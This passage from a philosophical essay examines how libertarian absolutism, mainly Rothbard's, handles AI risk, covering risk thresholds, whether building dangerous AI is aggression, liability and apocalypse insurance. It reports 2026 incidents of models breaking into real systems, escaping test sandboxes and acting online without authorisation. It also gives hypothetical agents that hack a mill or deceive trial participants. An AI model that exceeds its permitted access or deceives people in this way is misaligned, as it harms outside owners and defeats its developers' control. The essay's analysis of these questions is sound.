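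Tarsney tries to derive the cut-off instead of choosing it. Suppose you have a ticket to the match but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. For an absolutist, breaking a promise is the worst possible outcome and keeping one is the best. The outcomes where you made no promise fall in between, and among these, going to the match is better than painting. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting is at least as likely as the match to turn out as well as any given outcome, and more likely for some, so you have no reason to choose the match. If the chance is 49%, the match has a 51% chance of turning out at least as well as going when you made no promise, while painting has only a 49% chance. The argument against going no longer works, so the cut-off is 50%.

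A 50% limit on risk isn't arbitrary, but it is far too high for serious wrongs. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not sentence a man who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He treats 50% as the most risk any absolutist could accept, and allows for stricter principles.

The argument also depends on treating a kept promise as the best possible outcome. Libertarian rights mostly require you to leave people alone, and not killing a stranger is hardly an exceptionally good outcome. If respecting his rights is merely normal, the same reasoning forbids only acts that are certain to kill him. Tarsney thinks he can repair this by taking account of people's general uncertainty about how good their options are, which can also lower the cut-off towards zero. But the correct cut-off then depends on how uncertain the person taking the risk is, which is an odd basis for someone else's right not to be killed.

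Others avoid choosing a probability. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs suggests that you may take a risk only if you know that your act won't violate the prohibition. *Moral Priorities under Risk* (2018), by Chad Lee-Stronach, proposes that people may ignore sufficiently small risks. Martin Smith builds on this proposal, but would decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the bad outcome would be, rather than how improbable. Both Isaacs's and Smith's ideas fit ordinary driving quite well, since it would take something unusual for a careful driver to kill someone. They help less with a new kind of AI system, because nobody has enough experience of it to know how it normally behaves.

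People who don't believe in absolute rights have a much simpler method. Huemer gives the reason against violating a right a large but finite weight, W, and multiplies it by the probability of a violation. If killing someone counts as heavily as a thousand deaths you fail to prevent, a 0.6% chance of killing someone counts as heavily as six of those deaths. The firm may run one test if it saves more than six lives, and both if together they save more than twelve. W is as hard to justify as p*, so Huemer's method is arbitrary too. But because the risks add up and there is no threshold at 1%, he never has to forbid two acts together after permitting each of them.

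An absolutist can fairly answer that p* and a threshold for harm do different jobs. A threshold for harm lets you knowingly kill an innocent person if enough lives are at stake, while p* only lets you act when you probably won't kill anyone. Tarsney tries to wear this difference away in small steps:

1. You may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person if that will save ten others.
2. So a thousand people may each do the same, with different lives at stake.
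3. So you may do it a thousand times yourself.
4. So you may do it all at once, with a button that has the same effect as a thousand separate ones.
5. So you may press that button even if you can't run the risks separately.
6. So you may press it even if it is certain to kill exactly ten of the thousand people at risk.
7. So you may press it even if you know their names.

By the end, you are knowingly killing ten innocent people to save ten thousand. From the second step onwards, somebody was almost certain to die, since a thousand independent 1% risks give a 99.996% chance of at least one death.

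Tarsney thinks an absolutist does best to stop before the fifth step and insist that a thousand separate choices differ from a single one. A company could then release a risky system to a thousand customers if it could decide about each separately, but not if it had to release it to all or none. Stopping before the seventh step is more natural, because many people feel differently about victims they can name, but an absolute right should also protect people they can't name.

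Rothbardians could accept an arbitrary limit on risk as a matter of law, just as legislators choose a voting age from a sensible range. But their society would have no legislature, so competing private courts would have to set the limit. One court might let its customers impose a risk of one in a million, and another a risk of one in a hundred. An AI company would have good reason to sign up with the second court, and its AI would endanger the customers of both.

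## Is building dangerous AI already aggression?

Absolutists could more easily justify stopping dangerous AI if building it were itself an attack. The non-aggression principle permits force against an attacker, so people who shut the system down would be defending themselves and would need no catastrophe exception. They would not owe the developers compensation or have to stand trial for a rights violation, however heroic. They would not need a government either, since Rothbard holds that anyone who may defend himself may hire others to do it for him.

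If building the system is not an attack, someone who breaks into the laboratory and pulls out the cables is the aggressor, and the developers may throw him out by force.

### Rothbard's overt act

Rothbard allows force against some people who have not yet hurt anyone. A mugger who shows you a gun and demands your wallet may never fire, but Rothbard treats his threat as equivalent to an attack. But the threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct", and the person making it must have begun to carry it out through some overt act, so you may not shoot a man across the street because he gives you an angry look.

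Rothbard insists on an overt act because he thinks rulers can excuse any tyranny once vague and future dangers justify force. Supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s argued that drinkers were more likely to commit crimes, so banning alcohol would protect everyone else. Rothbard answers that a government could use the same reasoning to make everyone take vitamins, on the theory that people who lack them become irritable and irritable people commit crimes. He therefore requires whoever uses force to prove that an attack has begun.

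Rothbard applies similar standards to pollution in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982). Someone who sues a factory would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that its smoke actually harmed him. Rothbard says the courts should leave a person alone if it is unclear whether he is committing aggression.

By these standards, a company that trains an AI model on its own computers is not an aggressor. It has not physically harmed its neighbours or their houses, and it has threatened nobody. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger from AI is alarming, but it is a prediction and falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

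Rothbard's examples differ from AI because a drinker still has to decide to hit someone, and most drinkers don't. If the more worried AI researchers are right, building the system could lead to disaster without anyone else deciding to cause it. A closer comparison is a man who leaves a time bomb in a railway station on Monday, set for Friday. Nobody has to wait until Friday to stop him. So "immediate" must mean that the attacker has already started something that will cause the harm unless someone intervenes, even if the harm is days away.

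That reading helps people who want to stop AI developers, but they still have to show that the developers have started such a process. No method of finding out what a new AI system will do is as reliable as reading the timer on a bomb.

Libertarians disagree about whether people must wait for an attack even when waiting will leave them defenceless. In *Property Rights and Gun Control* (2021), the economist Tate Fegley and the philosopher Łukasz Dominiak discuss a woman whose husband has beaten her and will very probably do it again. They say that killing him in his sleep is not self-defence, because a sleeping man is not attacking anyone. Walter Block replied that the killing would be justified if she had no other way to avoid more beatings.

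Rothbard's text supports Fegley and Dominiak. But we usually make people wait before using force so that the other person has a chance to stop and the defender has a chance to find out whether she is mistaken. If waiting means that she can no longer defend herself, we have to weigh those reasons against her life. An AI system that could disable its opponents before they responded would raise the same problem for everyone. Block would permit earlier force, but only against people who really were going to attack, and he assumes we know that the husband is one of them.

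### Weapons that nobody can aim

Rothbard himself once condemned the "very existence" of nuclear weapons, whether or not anyone used them. In *War, Peace, and the State*, Rothbard (1963) argues that an archer or a rifleman can aim at a criminal and spare everyone else, while anyone who drops a nuclear bomb will almost always kill innocent people too. He calls nuclear disarmament the highest political good of the age, because murder on a scale that threatens human survival is the worst crime anyone could commit. He describes that crime as "imminent", although no state had launched its missiles.

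Rothbard's essay encourages an absolutist who is afraid of AI, but it doesn't go as far as he needs. Rothbard says that using nuclear weapons, or threatening to use them, is a crime. He also condemns their existence, but he doesn't say that someone who merely owns one has attacked his neighbours. He was writing mainly about governments, which he thinks pay for their weapons with stolen money, so in his view people who dismantle a government's missiles take nothing that it rightfully owns. An AI company that raised its money from willing investors has a much better claim to its computers.

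In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Walter and Matthew Block (2000) extend the argument to private owners by asking whether anyone could use a given weapon purely in defence. A bazooka passes this test because a careful user can hit only the attacker, but a hydrogen bomb in a city fails it. They conclude that the law may forbid the bomb even if its owner only wants to admire it, and suggest that he display the empty casing instead.

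The answer depends on how close together people live. If a thousand people lived evenly spread across Jupiter, the Blocks would let each of them keep an atom bomb in the basement. In a world as crowded as a packed phone booth, they would ban pistols and perhaps knives.

The Blocks make an exception for nuclear power stations, aircraft and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses. These could also kill innocent people in an accident, but the Blocks say they are not weapons. An AI laboratory looks more like the virus laboratory than like the bomb in a man's basement.

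Fegley and Dominiak deny that owning a bomb can violate anyone's rights. They argue that people violate rights by acting, and that owning something is not an act. Block answered that a kidnapper who keeps his victim in the basement is still committing a crime, even though he captured her long ago. In *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, Fegley and Dominiak (2025) respond that the kidnapper acted when he locked her up, and that her captivity since then is the effect of that act. Otherwise, they say, he would go on kidnapping her while he slept, and even after he died.

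This argument is ingenious, but a living kidnapper surely wrongs his victim every day that he could unlock the door and doesn't. The argument also does little to defend AI developers, because training and running a model are actions. At most it would apply to a company that had finished training a dangerous model and locked it away without running it.

Fegley and Dominiak's other objection is more useful to AI developers. The Blocks had written that if the law considers anyone's feelings about a nuclear bomb, it should consider the frightened neighbours' rather than the owner's. Fegley and Dominiak imagine a neighbour, Karen, who is terrified of the rifle next door. If her fear is enough to make the rifle a threat, its owner loses his right to it. Block replied that people can aim rifles but can't aim nuclear bombs. That is a good reply, but it relies on a fact about the weapons and makes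 Karen's feelings irrelevant. Public fear of AI is irrelevant for the same reason, so someone who wants to stop a company by force has to show what its system can do.

Fegley and Dominiak would instead ask who was there first. They cite Rothbard's example of an airport built among empty fields. People who later buy houses nearby can't complain about the noise, because the airport has already homesteaded the right to make it. Likewise, settlers who arrive on a distant planet can't make the first inhabitant give up his bomb. This approach doesn't help AI companies much, because everyone born before a company began its work was there first. The company might say that children born afterwards have, in effect, moved in next to the airport, but they didn't choose to be born there, and the right to make noise over a field doesn't include the right to endanger people who later enter it.

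Nuclear weapons remain a contentious subject among Rothbard's followers. One writer for the Mises Institute nominated an article by Bertrand Lemennicier on nuclear proliferation as the stupidest libertarian article ever written. Another Mises Institute article answers a critic named Freiman, who says the usual arguments for gun rights imply that a man may also keep an atomic bomb he built from materials he owned. Freiman concludes that we should settle gun control by weighing its benefits and drawbacks. The article replies that Rothbard's theory of rights avoids this objection.

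### Is an uncontrollable AI system like a bomb?

Someone who wants to use the argument about bombs against AI developers could put it like this:

1. The law may forbid people to own a weapon if nobody can confine its harm to aggressors.
2. Nobody could confine the harm from an AI system that its makers can't control.
3. Such a system is a weapon, or enough like one.
4. So the law may forbid people to build it.

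The first premise seems to conflict with Rothbard's claims in *The Ethics of Liberty* that everyone has an absolute right to bear arms and that the crime lies in using weapons to attack or threaten people. But as the Blocks note, he repeats his argument against nuclear weapons later in the book. The two passages are consistent if the right to bear arms covers only weapons that someone could use rightfully. A rifle can stop a burglar, but almost nobody on Earth could use a hydrogen bomb without killing bystanders.

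That reading makes the first premise plausible but weakens the comparison with AI, because people can use AI systems rightfully in many ways. The same system might help one person plan an attack and help thousands of others translate letters or find bugs in their software. The Blocks accept that even a hydrogen bomb would be legitimate if its owner could use it to destroy an approaching meteor and had a rocket to carry it there. If one rare defensive use can make a bomb legitimate, the many ordinary uses of AI should count strongly in its favor.

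A technology's benefits count for less if nobody can get them without the danger. Suppose a medicine cures headaches but turns into a poisonous gas when anyone opens the bottle, killing everyone in the street. Its maker can't defend selling it on the grounds that it cures headaches. A superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people at nearly everything, might likewise have no safe use if its makers had no way to direct it, whatever they hoped to do with it.

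The second premise depends on what it means to lose control. Someone who explodes a hydrogen bomb over a city knows it will kill innocent people. An AI system that its makers can't control might kill people, but it might also do what they wanted or fail harmlessly, so it is more like a missile whose direction nobody can predict. The Blocks would ban a projectile that nobody could aim at all, but not one that sometimes misses, because even a good archer sometimes hits the wrong person. Developers can partly direct their present systems, so this standard seems to allow those systems. The premise is more plausible for a future system that could resist correction.

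As for the third premise, the Blocks never quite explain why it should matter so much whether something is a weapon, since an escaped virus can kill people just as an explosion can. They point out that a ban on everything that could kill bystanders in the worst case would ground every aircraft, but this only shows that they need to draw a line somewhere. A better reason to treat a bomb differently from a power station is that only the bomb kills innocent people when it works properly. An AI disaster would come from something going wrong, so AI belongs with power stations and planes.

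But we accept planes because engineers know how to make them safe and crashes are rare. If an airline put passengers in a new aircraft that its engineers couldn't steer, we would not call the crash an accident in the same sense. The case for treating an AI system like a bomb is therefore strongest when its makers know they can't control it and run it anyway.

Developers can also say they don't mean to threaten anyone, unlike governments that point missiles at one another. Fegley and Dominiak would accept this, because they think a weapon is a threat only if its owner's acts and intentions make it one. This is a good defence against a charge of intimidation, but it doesn't help if the system invades someone's property, because Rothbard and Block hold people strictly liable for that, whatever they intended.

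Block has given developers one more argument, probably unintentionally, but it rests on a false principle. He defends legalising blackmail by claiming that two acts that are legal separately can't be illegal together. An AI company could similarly say that because it may buy chips, hire engineers and run programs, it may do all of these together. The principle is false because, for example, you may not swing an axe while standing in a bus queue, although you may do either separately. Fegley and Dominiak point out that Block doesn't follow it himself when he discusses nuclear bombs. He lets people live on Earth and lets people on Jupiter own bombs, but doesn't let people on Earth own them.

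Together, these points limit the argument to systems that would probably harm bystanders in normal use and that nobody could make safe. This is a small class, and developers would deny that they are building a system in it.

### Is uninsured risk a kind of theft?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2023 that libertarians don't need to compare AI to a weapon. If a company takes a huge risk with your life and couldn't pay for the damage, it keeps the profits when things go well and leaves you with the loss when they don't. Soares calls this theft with extra steps. His argument runs roughly as follows:

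1. A person may not take your property without your consent, and must pay for any that he destroys.
2. Someone who risks destroying more than he could ever pay for makes you bear part of the cost of his venture.
3. You never agreed to bear it.
4. So he is taking something from you now, whether or not the disaster happens.

Soares starts with a factory whose lead dust blows onto a neighbour's land and threatens her child's health. Many libertarians would make the factory pay for the harm. Soares thinks they should likewise make AI companies pay in advance for the right to endanger people, by buying what he calls apocalypse insurance. He thinks a free market requires this, just as it requires people not to steal.

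Rothbard's texts contain a strong reply. Dust physically lands on the neighbour's property and gets into her child's lungs, while a risk that never materialises touches neither. Rothbard does recognise what he calls implicit theft, but his examples all involve someone who keeps another person's property, such as a man who drives off in a car and refuses to pay the $1,000 he promised, or a borrower who refuses to repay a loan. An AI company that trains a model isn't keeping the property of the people it puts at risk.

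Soares could say that the company takes your safety, which is worth money to you. But Rothbard thinks you own things, not their value. People who ruin Smith's shop by boycotting it cost him a lot of money without violating his rights. By the same reasoning, a company doesn't steal from you merely by making your future less secure.

The argument would also cover much smaller risks. An uninsured poor man driving to work could kill a surgeon and never be able to compensate her family. Soares's reasoning seems to imply that he steals from everyone he passes, while a millionaire who drives just as badly steals from nobody. Soares could reply that the poor man's risk is tiny and that other drivers impose similar risks on him. That is fair, but it brings back the problem of how large a risk has to be before it violates rights.

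Soares still has a good point about payment. Libertarians often tell people to wait for the harm and then sue, which assumes that the wrongdoer can pay and the victim is alive to be paid. Both assumptions may be false after an AI disaster. But on Rothbard's account a debtor steals only when he fails to pay what he owes, so the company would become a thief only after the disaster. If suing wouldn't work, that is a reason to want a better remedy, but it doesn't prove that the company has already taken anything.

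Soares supports a state-enforced international shutdown of AI development, though he doesn't rely on his libertarian argument to settle policy. He would prefer people to solve the problem without coercion, but he doubts that they can.

### From research to a break-in

An AI system passes through several stages before it could hurt anyone, and the case for force changes as it does.

The case for calling the building of dangerous AI aggression is weakest during research. Rothbard says that a speaker who urges a crowd to burn and loot is not responsible if they do it, because each of them chose to. A scientist who publishes a new training method has done much less than that. Rothbard does hold people responsible if they help to plan a crime, so a scientist who designs a system for a known terrorist would share the guilt.

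The Blocks face a similar problem with bomb parts. They ask whether someone may keep a bomb if its trigger is a mile away, then a hundred yards, ten feet, an inch and a millimetre. They admit they have no real answer beyond asking what a reasonable person would think, and they consider it absurd to ban everyone from storing the raw materials. The materials for a dangerous AI system include mathematics and computer chips, which people also use for nearly everything else.

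Training is harder to judge. Suppose the man in Friedman's example points his revolver, loaded with one bullet, at someone asleep. He hasn't frightened his victim, and the chamber is probably empty, yet surely you may knock the gun away. So an absolutist should accept that creating a risk can sometimes be an overt act, even if nobody feels threatened and the harm is unlikely. Rothbard's demand for proof can still be met, because you can prove beyond doubt that the gun is loaded without proving that it will fire.

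People who want to stop a training run would need comparable evidence about that particular run. Some experts' belief that AI in general might kill everyone isn't enough, just as knowing that some men own revolvers isn't enough. The case would be much more like that of the man with the revolver if a company's own tests had shown that its system would seize outside computers whenever it could, and the company kept training it with a weak barrier between it and the internet. On that evidence, an absolutist could treat the training run as an attack under way. He would be stretching Rothbard's words, since Rothbard calls any talk of "risk" an excuse for aggression, but Rothbard would have trouble defending the sleeper without stretching them too.

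When an AI system causes harm after its release, the company's responsibility often depends on whether a person or the system itself did the harm. If a customer uses the system to rob a bank, Rothbard would blame the customer, who chose to do it. If the system robs the bank without anyone telling it to, no free human choice separates the company from the victim. The company is more like someone who opens a tiger's cage in a busy street. Opening the cage is an overt act, and a bystander may slam it shut before the tiger moves. But to justify using force before a release, people would have to know that the system was dangerous in the same way, and most AI systems that companies have released so far have not behaved like that.

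Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that year in which its Claude models entered other people's real computer systems uninvited. The models were taking tests of their hacking ability and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had connected them to the internet. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

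As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released versions. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four.

An absolutist can call the break-ins aggression without any theory of risk. The owners of the database hadn't let the model in, and for Rothbard it doesn't matter that nobody at Anthropic wanted the model to get in. The owners would have been entitled to cut it off by force while it was there. The scanning is less clearly aggression. A court would have to decide whether it was more like looking at 9,000 houses from the street or like trying their doors.

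Once the attacks were over, the victims could do little in self-defence. Anthropic's first search missed one incident from January, which it found only in August. The victims could still demand restitution, but they would have to work out who had invaded their systems, since an outside firm had built the tests and Anthropic had supplied the models. Rothbard rejects vicarious liability, which makes one person pay for another's wrong, so the victims couldn't simply sue whichever company had more money.

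The break-ins also don't entitle anyone to close Anthropic down. Rothbard thinks a criminal loses his rights only to the extent that he has violated someone else's, so a shopkeeper may not shoot a boy for stealing bubble gum. Likewise, a company doesn't lose the right to run all its other computers because its model got into one database. The incidents matter more as evidence that a model can invade property without anyone intending it, even when its makers believe they have shut it in. After several such cases, a company that ran the same kind of test with no better barrier would find it hard to call the danger vague.

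The barrier can also fail without a mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its search after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the access is deliberate, whoever runs such a test can't blame a faulty connection for what the model does.

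Even when someone may use force against a system, he has to spare innocent people. In Rothbard's example, a victim of theft may chase the thief but may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to stop him. A defender who cut the power to a whole data centre could similarly harm a hospital whose records were stored there. He would have to find a narrower way to stop the system, unless the hospital agreed.

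### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

A ban of this kind fails Rothbard's test for the same reason Prohibition does. It would restrain developers because of what their work might lead to, without proof that any particular developer had begun an attack. The precursor rule is especially hard for him to accept, because a trait that might lead to superintelligence, which might then kill people, is about as remote a sign of aggression as failing to take a vitamin pill.

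The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, it would punish people for building and running systems that millions of others already use peacefully. This is a serious objection to the bill as written, but Congress could answer it by drafting a narrower ban. Casar has since called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

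A Rothbardian would also oppose the narrower ban if it covered developers who had attacked nobody. Someone who follows the Blocks might support it if it covered only systems that nobody could control or use safely, since the Blocks already accept a ban on hydrogen bombs in cities. But the law would have to specify how to recognise such a system before anyone ran it, and developers would have to be able to challenge the evidence in court. A ban based on a list of suspicious traits would be more like a ban on storing zinc because some bombs contain it.

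Even a ban that punished only real aggressors would need people to enforce it. Rothbard would not let a new department enforcing the ban be funded by taxes or force witnesses to testify, and he would let private defence agencies do the same work. So he could agree with Sanders that a particular system was an attack on everyone and still refuse to pay for the officials who shut it down.

Rothbard would have fewer objections to a law that stopped the government itself from building dangerous AI systems. In 1963 he wanted people to press their own governments to give up weapons that they could not aim only at the guilty. A Rothbardian can make the same demand about an uncontrollable AI system that an army builds with taxpayers' money. Stopping that project would not violate the army's property rights, because in his view the army had no right to the money.

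## How much could tort liability and restitution do?

Under Rothbard's rules, developers who have attacked nobody may keep working, but they must pay if their system later invades someone's property. Tort law lets people sue over wrongs such as punches, car crashes and trespass, but not broken contracts. Rothbard wanted it to absorb all of criminal law, so that victims would bring every case themselves and no prosecutor would act for "society". His followers therefore have to rely on tort law for most of what other people expect from regulators and police.

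### Six rules and a flour mill

Rothbard set out his rules of liability in *Law, property rights, and air pollution*. He had smoke and noise in mind, but he meant the rules to cover every tort:

1. Liability is strict, which means that anyone who invades a person's body or property must pay, however careful he was.
2. If the victim can't see, smell or otherwise sense the invasion, he must show that it harmed him.
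3. The burden of proof falls on the victim.
4. He must prove that this defendant caused this harm.
5. He must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.
6. Only the person who committed the invasion pays. His employer doesn't, unless the employer told him to do it.

Suppose a bakery pays to use an AI company's agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and asks it to find cheaper flour. Although neither the bakery nor the AI company wants it to, the agent breaks into a mill's computers to read the price list and then deletes the order book, which costs the mill $2 million.

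Strict liability helps the mill a great deal. Rothbard discusses an 1896 case in which a shopkeeper, facing a rioting mob, shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. An appeals court sided with the shopkeeper because a reasonable man might have made the same mistake. Rothbard thinks the shopkeeper should have paid, since the policeman was attacking nobody. By that standard, the AI company can't escape liability by proving that it tested the agent for months.

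The lost orders are plainly harm. If the agent had only read the price list and left, the mill would have a weaker case. Rothbard points out that radio waves cross everyone's land without affecting how anyone uses it, and he counts such crossings as aggression only if someone proves they do harm. The mill could answer that a program running on its computer uses the computer, just as a trespasser uses the lawn he stands on.

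Computers keep logs, so the mill may find it easier to prove who broke in than a farmer would to prove whose smoke killed his apples. But logs don't help with harms that show up only in statistics. Suppose an AI system that runs a city's waterworks adds too much of some chemical, and cancer cases rise from 100 a year to 150. The system has caused a third of the cases, but no patient can show that his is one of them. Rothbard would not accept even a 51% probability as proof, which he considers scarcely better than chance, so none of the patients would get anything.

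Absolutists disagree about strict liability. In the Mises Institute's *The Great Fiction*, Hans-Hermann Hoppe accepts Rothbard's demand for individual proof but calls his rule overly "objectivistic" because it ignores important subjective conditions. If those conditions include what people intended or could have foreseen, an AI company whose agent broke into a computer system could argue that nobody at the company intended the break-in or had reason to expect it. Claude models broke into several real systems during security tests in 2026, so developers would now find it harder to argue that they had no reason to expect a break-in.

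### Who broke into the mill?

Rothbard's sixth rule could leave the mill without compensation. In 1862 an English court made a bus company pay for an accident even though the company had ordered its drivers not to obstruct other vehicles. Rothbard would make only the driver pay. If the AI agent is like the driver, the AI company avoids liability because it told the agent not to break into computers. The mill can then sue only the agent, which owns nothing.

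An absolutist has a good reason to reject that comparison. Rothbard exempts the employer from liability because another person chose to do wrong and can answer for it. Today's AI agents can't own money or stand trial. A developer might compare the agent to a wild animal, since Rothbard doesn't hold landowners liable for harm by animals native to their land. But somebody built the agent and switched it on, so it is more like a tractor its owner left running.

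Rothbard's privity rule suggests that the bakery, rather than the AI company, should be liable for the harm the agent causes. Under this nineteenth-century rule, someone who buys a faulty watch may sue only the shop that sold it. Rothbard extends the rule to exhaust fumes, so people who breathe them may sue the drivers but not the carmaker, who doesn't know how anyone will use the car. By analogy, the bakery would owe the mill $2 million, which few bakeries can spare, and could recover it from the AI company only if their contract allowed that.

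The analogy is weaker if the agent runs on the AI company's own computers. A carmaker hands over the car, but here the company's machines sent the commands that wiped the order book. The analogy works better for models that anyone can download and run. Someone harmed by one of those could sue only the person who ran it, even if that person was a teenager with no savings.

Rothbard makes the mill's case even harder by insisting that only individuals act, not corporations. The mill would apparently have to sue the engineer who launched the agent. Letting the mill collect from the company's assets would be more sensible, since the company's property did the damage. But shareholders would then pay for something they neither did nor ordered, which is the same reason Rothbard objects to making employers pay.

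### AI systems with money of their own

Some scholars do want AI systems to count as separate actors. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that, to protect humans, AI systems as capable as people should be able to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims. In their model, humans and AI systems can each attack or ignore the other. A side that attacks while the other ignores it gets 5,000 points, and each side gets 1,000 if both attack. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

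Trade changes this if courts enforce contracts. Each side then earns 3 points from every deal, and after 1,667 deals each has earned more than it could have won by attacking. But an AI system gains nothing from a deal if people may take its earnings or destroy it, so it also needs the right to own property and to sue.

If an AI agent owned money, the mill could sue the agent itself for damages. But Salib and Goldstein also want to impose duties on AI systems, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight. They write that damages in proportion to the harm "will not work" for these duties, because a breach often harms nobody at the time. They would instead base the penalty on how much the breach helped the system become too powerful to govern. An absolutist can't accept this because he thinks a court may act only on behalf of a victim.

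A Rothbardian would first have to decide whether an AI system can have rights. Rothbard saw some justice in the joke that we will recognise animals' rights when they petition for them. An AI system can produce a petition, so his followers would need a stricter test. They also have a practical reason to be cautious, because if an AI agent counts as a person, the sixth rule frees the company that made it from liability. AI companies could then give each agent $100, declare it independent and leave victims to sue the agent instead of the company.

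### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

Making the company pay for the mill's losses gives it a reason to protect mills, but little reason to guard against human extinction. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil tries to fix this. Like Rothbard, he wants strict liability, which American law already applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. He thinks ordinary negligence law is too narrow. After a crash, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, it would consider whether an AI company ran the usual tests, but not whether the company should have built the system.

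Weil adds punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. Nobody asked the system to deceive anyone, and a system that behaves like this could do much worse with more power. Weil would charge the company for the larger disaster it risked as well as for the participants' injuries.

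In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he imagines a system that had one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths, and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The expected loss is:

(1/10,000 × 1 million) + (1/1 million × 8 billion) = 100 + 8,000 = 8,100 lives

American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes this $81 billion. Weil would spread the sum over the smaller accidents such a system might cause. If he expected ten, the company would pay about $8.1 billion for each, on top of the victims' losses. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

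The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a simpler scheme in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it and it kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, for example because a system tries to hide its plans and fails. He would set the damages, D, with a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

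H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose M, which must be above zero, and F, which must be above one. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that helped cause the harm. Seven of the signs are that the system improved itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, and stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

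Suppose M is $1 million and F is 3. If three signs helped cause the mill's loss, the damages are $3 million × 27, or $81 million. If all eight did, the damages are almost $20 billion.

Weil objects that Hanson's formula is arbitrary, since it gives every sign the same weight and several of them are matters of degree. He is right, but his own method needs an estimate of how likely the system was to kill everyone, and experts disagree enormously about that. He would let each side call experts and have the jury decide, and he thinks errors in individual cases are acceptable as long as juries don't consistently lean one way. A company could predict what it would owe more easily under Hanson's formula than under Weil's method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers extinction likely, said that if countries enforced Hanson's scheme worldwide, "I could see it actually helping."

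An absolutist can accept the strict liability in both schemes but not the size of the damages. Rothbard allows punitive damages for intentional torts, and nobody intended the mill's loss. He would also consider $81 million disproportionate, since it is about forty times the mill's loss. Block's rule for thieves would roughly double the mill's $2 million. Hanson later suggested paying part of the damages to a "more diffuse recipient" than the victims, which makes that part a fine rather than restitution.

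A supporter of Weil could argue that a near miss is a separate wrong against everyone it endangered. Rothbard agrees with Randy Barnett that someone who attempts a murder and fails has still committed an assault if the intended victim finds out and is afraid. So perhaps everyone on Earth could sue after an AI system nearly escaped. But Rothbard requires an imminent threat, and the drug trial threatened nobody outside it. Most of the damages would also belong to people other than the patients in the trial, because everyone endangered would have a claim.

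Rothbard would object to Weil's calculation too, because he thinks risk is subjective and nobody can measure it. This objection goes too far, since insurers price risks every day and Rothbard himself recommends insurance as a way for people to share them.

### Making developers buy insurance

Hanson and Weil would both require developers to show that they could pay. In Weil's version, a regulator estimates the worst harm a system could do, and the developer must find an insurer willing to cover it. This gives the insurer, a cautious outsider, a say, which matters if the developer's managers don't believe in the danger. Weil was still presenting the idea in a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), with requirements that rise as models gain dangerous capabilities. A reply to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, suggests cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious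 laboratories.

Rothbard would object to this insurance requirement as he does to building codes. He says codes impose costs on builders whose buildings never fall down, and often let a builder who followed the code escape liability when his building does. Weil shares the second worry, and wants any safety law to state that it doesn't replace people's right to sue. An absolutist can't let the state close a company merely for being uninsured, so he can only hope that developers choose to buy cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions the "Overconfident, Optimistic Founders" of an immature industry, who seem unlikely to buy enough.

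### Paying people in advance

Ordinary insurance doesn't work for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be alive to make a claim. An insurer would therefore charge a developer little for such a policy. Nate Soares's apocalypse insurance avoids this problem by paying everyone in advance.

One of Soares's readers estimated the bill. He took a forecast that AI has a 0.38% chance of causing an apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its output, and divided the cost into 77 equal yearly payments. With world output at about $100 trillion a year, the sum is:

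0.0038 × 20 × $100 trillion = $7.6 trillion

$7.6 trillion ÷ 77 = about $99 billion a year

That is only about $12 a year for each person on Earth. The reader admitted that his figure was far too low because it counted output but not the value of people's lives. At $10 million a life, the same risk costs $304 trillion, or about $490 per person per year. If the risk is at least 10% within a decade, as Evan Hubinger estimates, each person should get about $100,000 a year, and the companies would owe eight times the world's output. Restitution could therefore amount to a modest tax on AI companies or an effective ban, depending on whose forecast the court believes.

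The scheme would also apply to many other people. By the reader's method, anyone whose work had a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. He wasn't sure whether this was unfair or he just had poor intuitions about such small chances.

An average also doesn't show what particular people would accept. Another reader said he would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. If a company has to agree on a price with everyone it endangers, one rich and cautious person can stop the project, and small children can't agree to a price at all.

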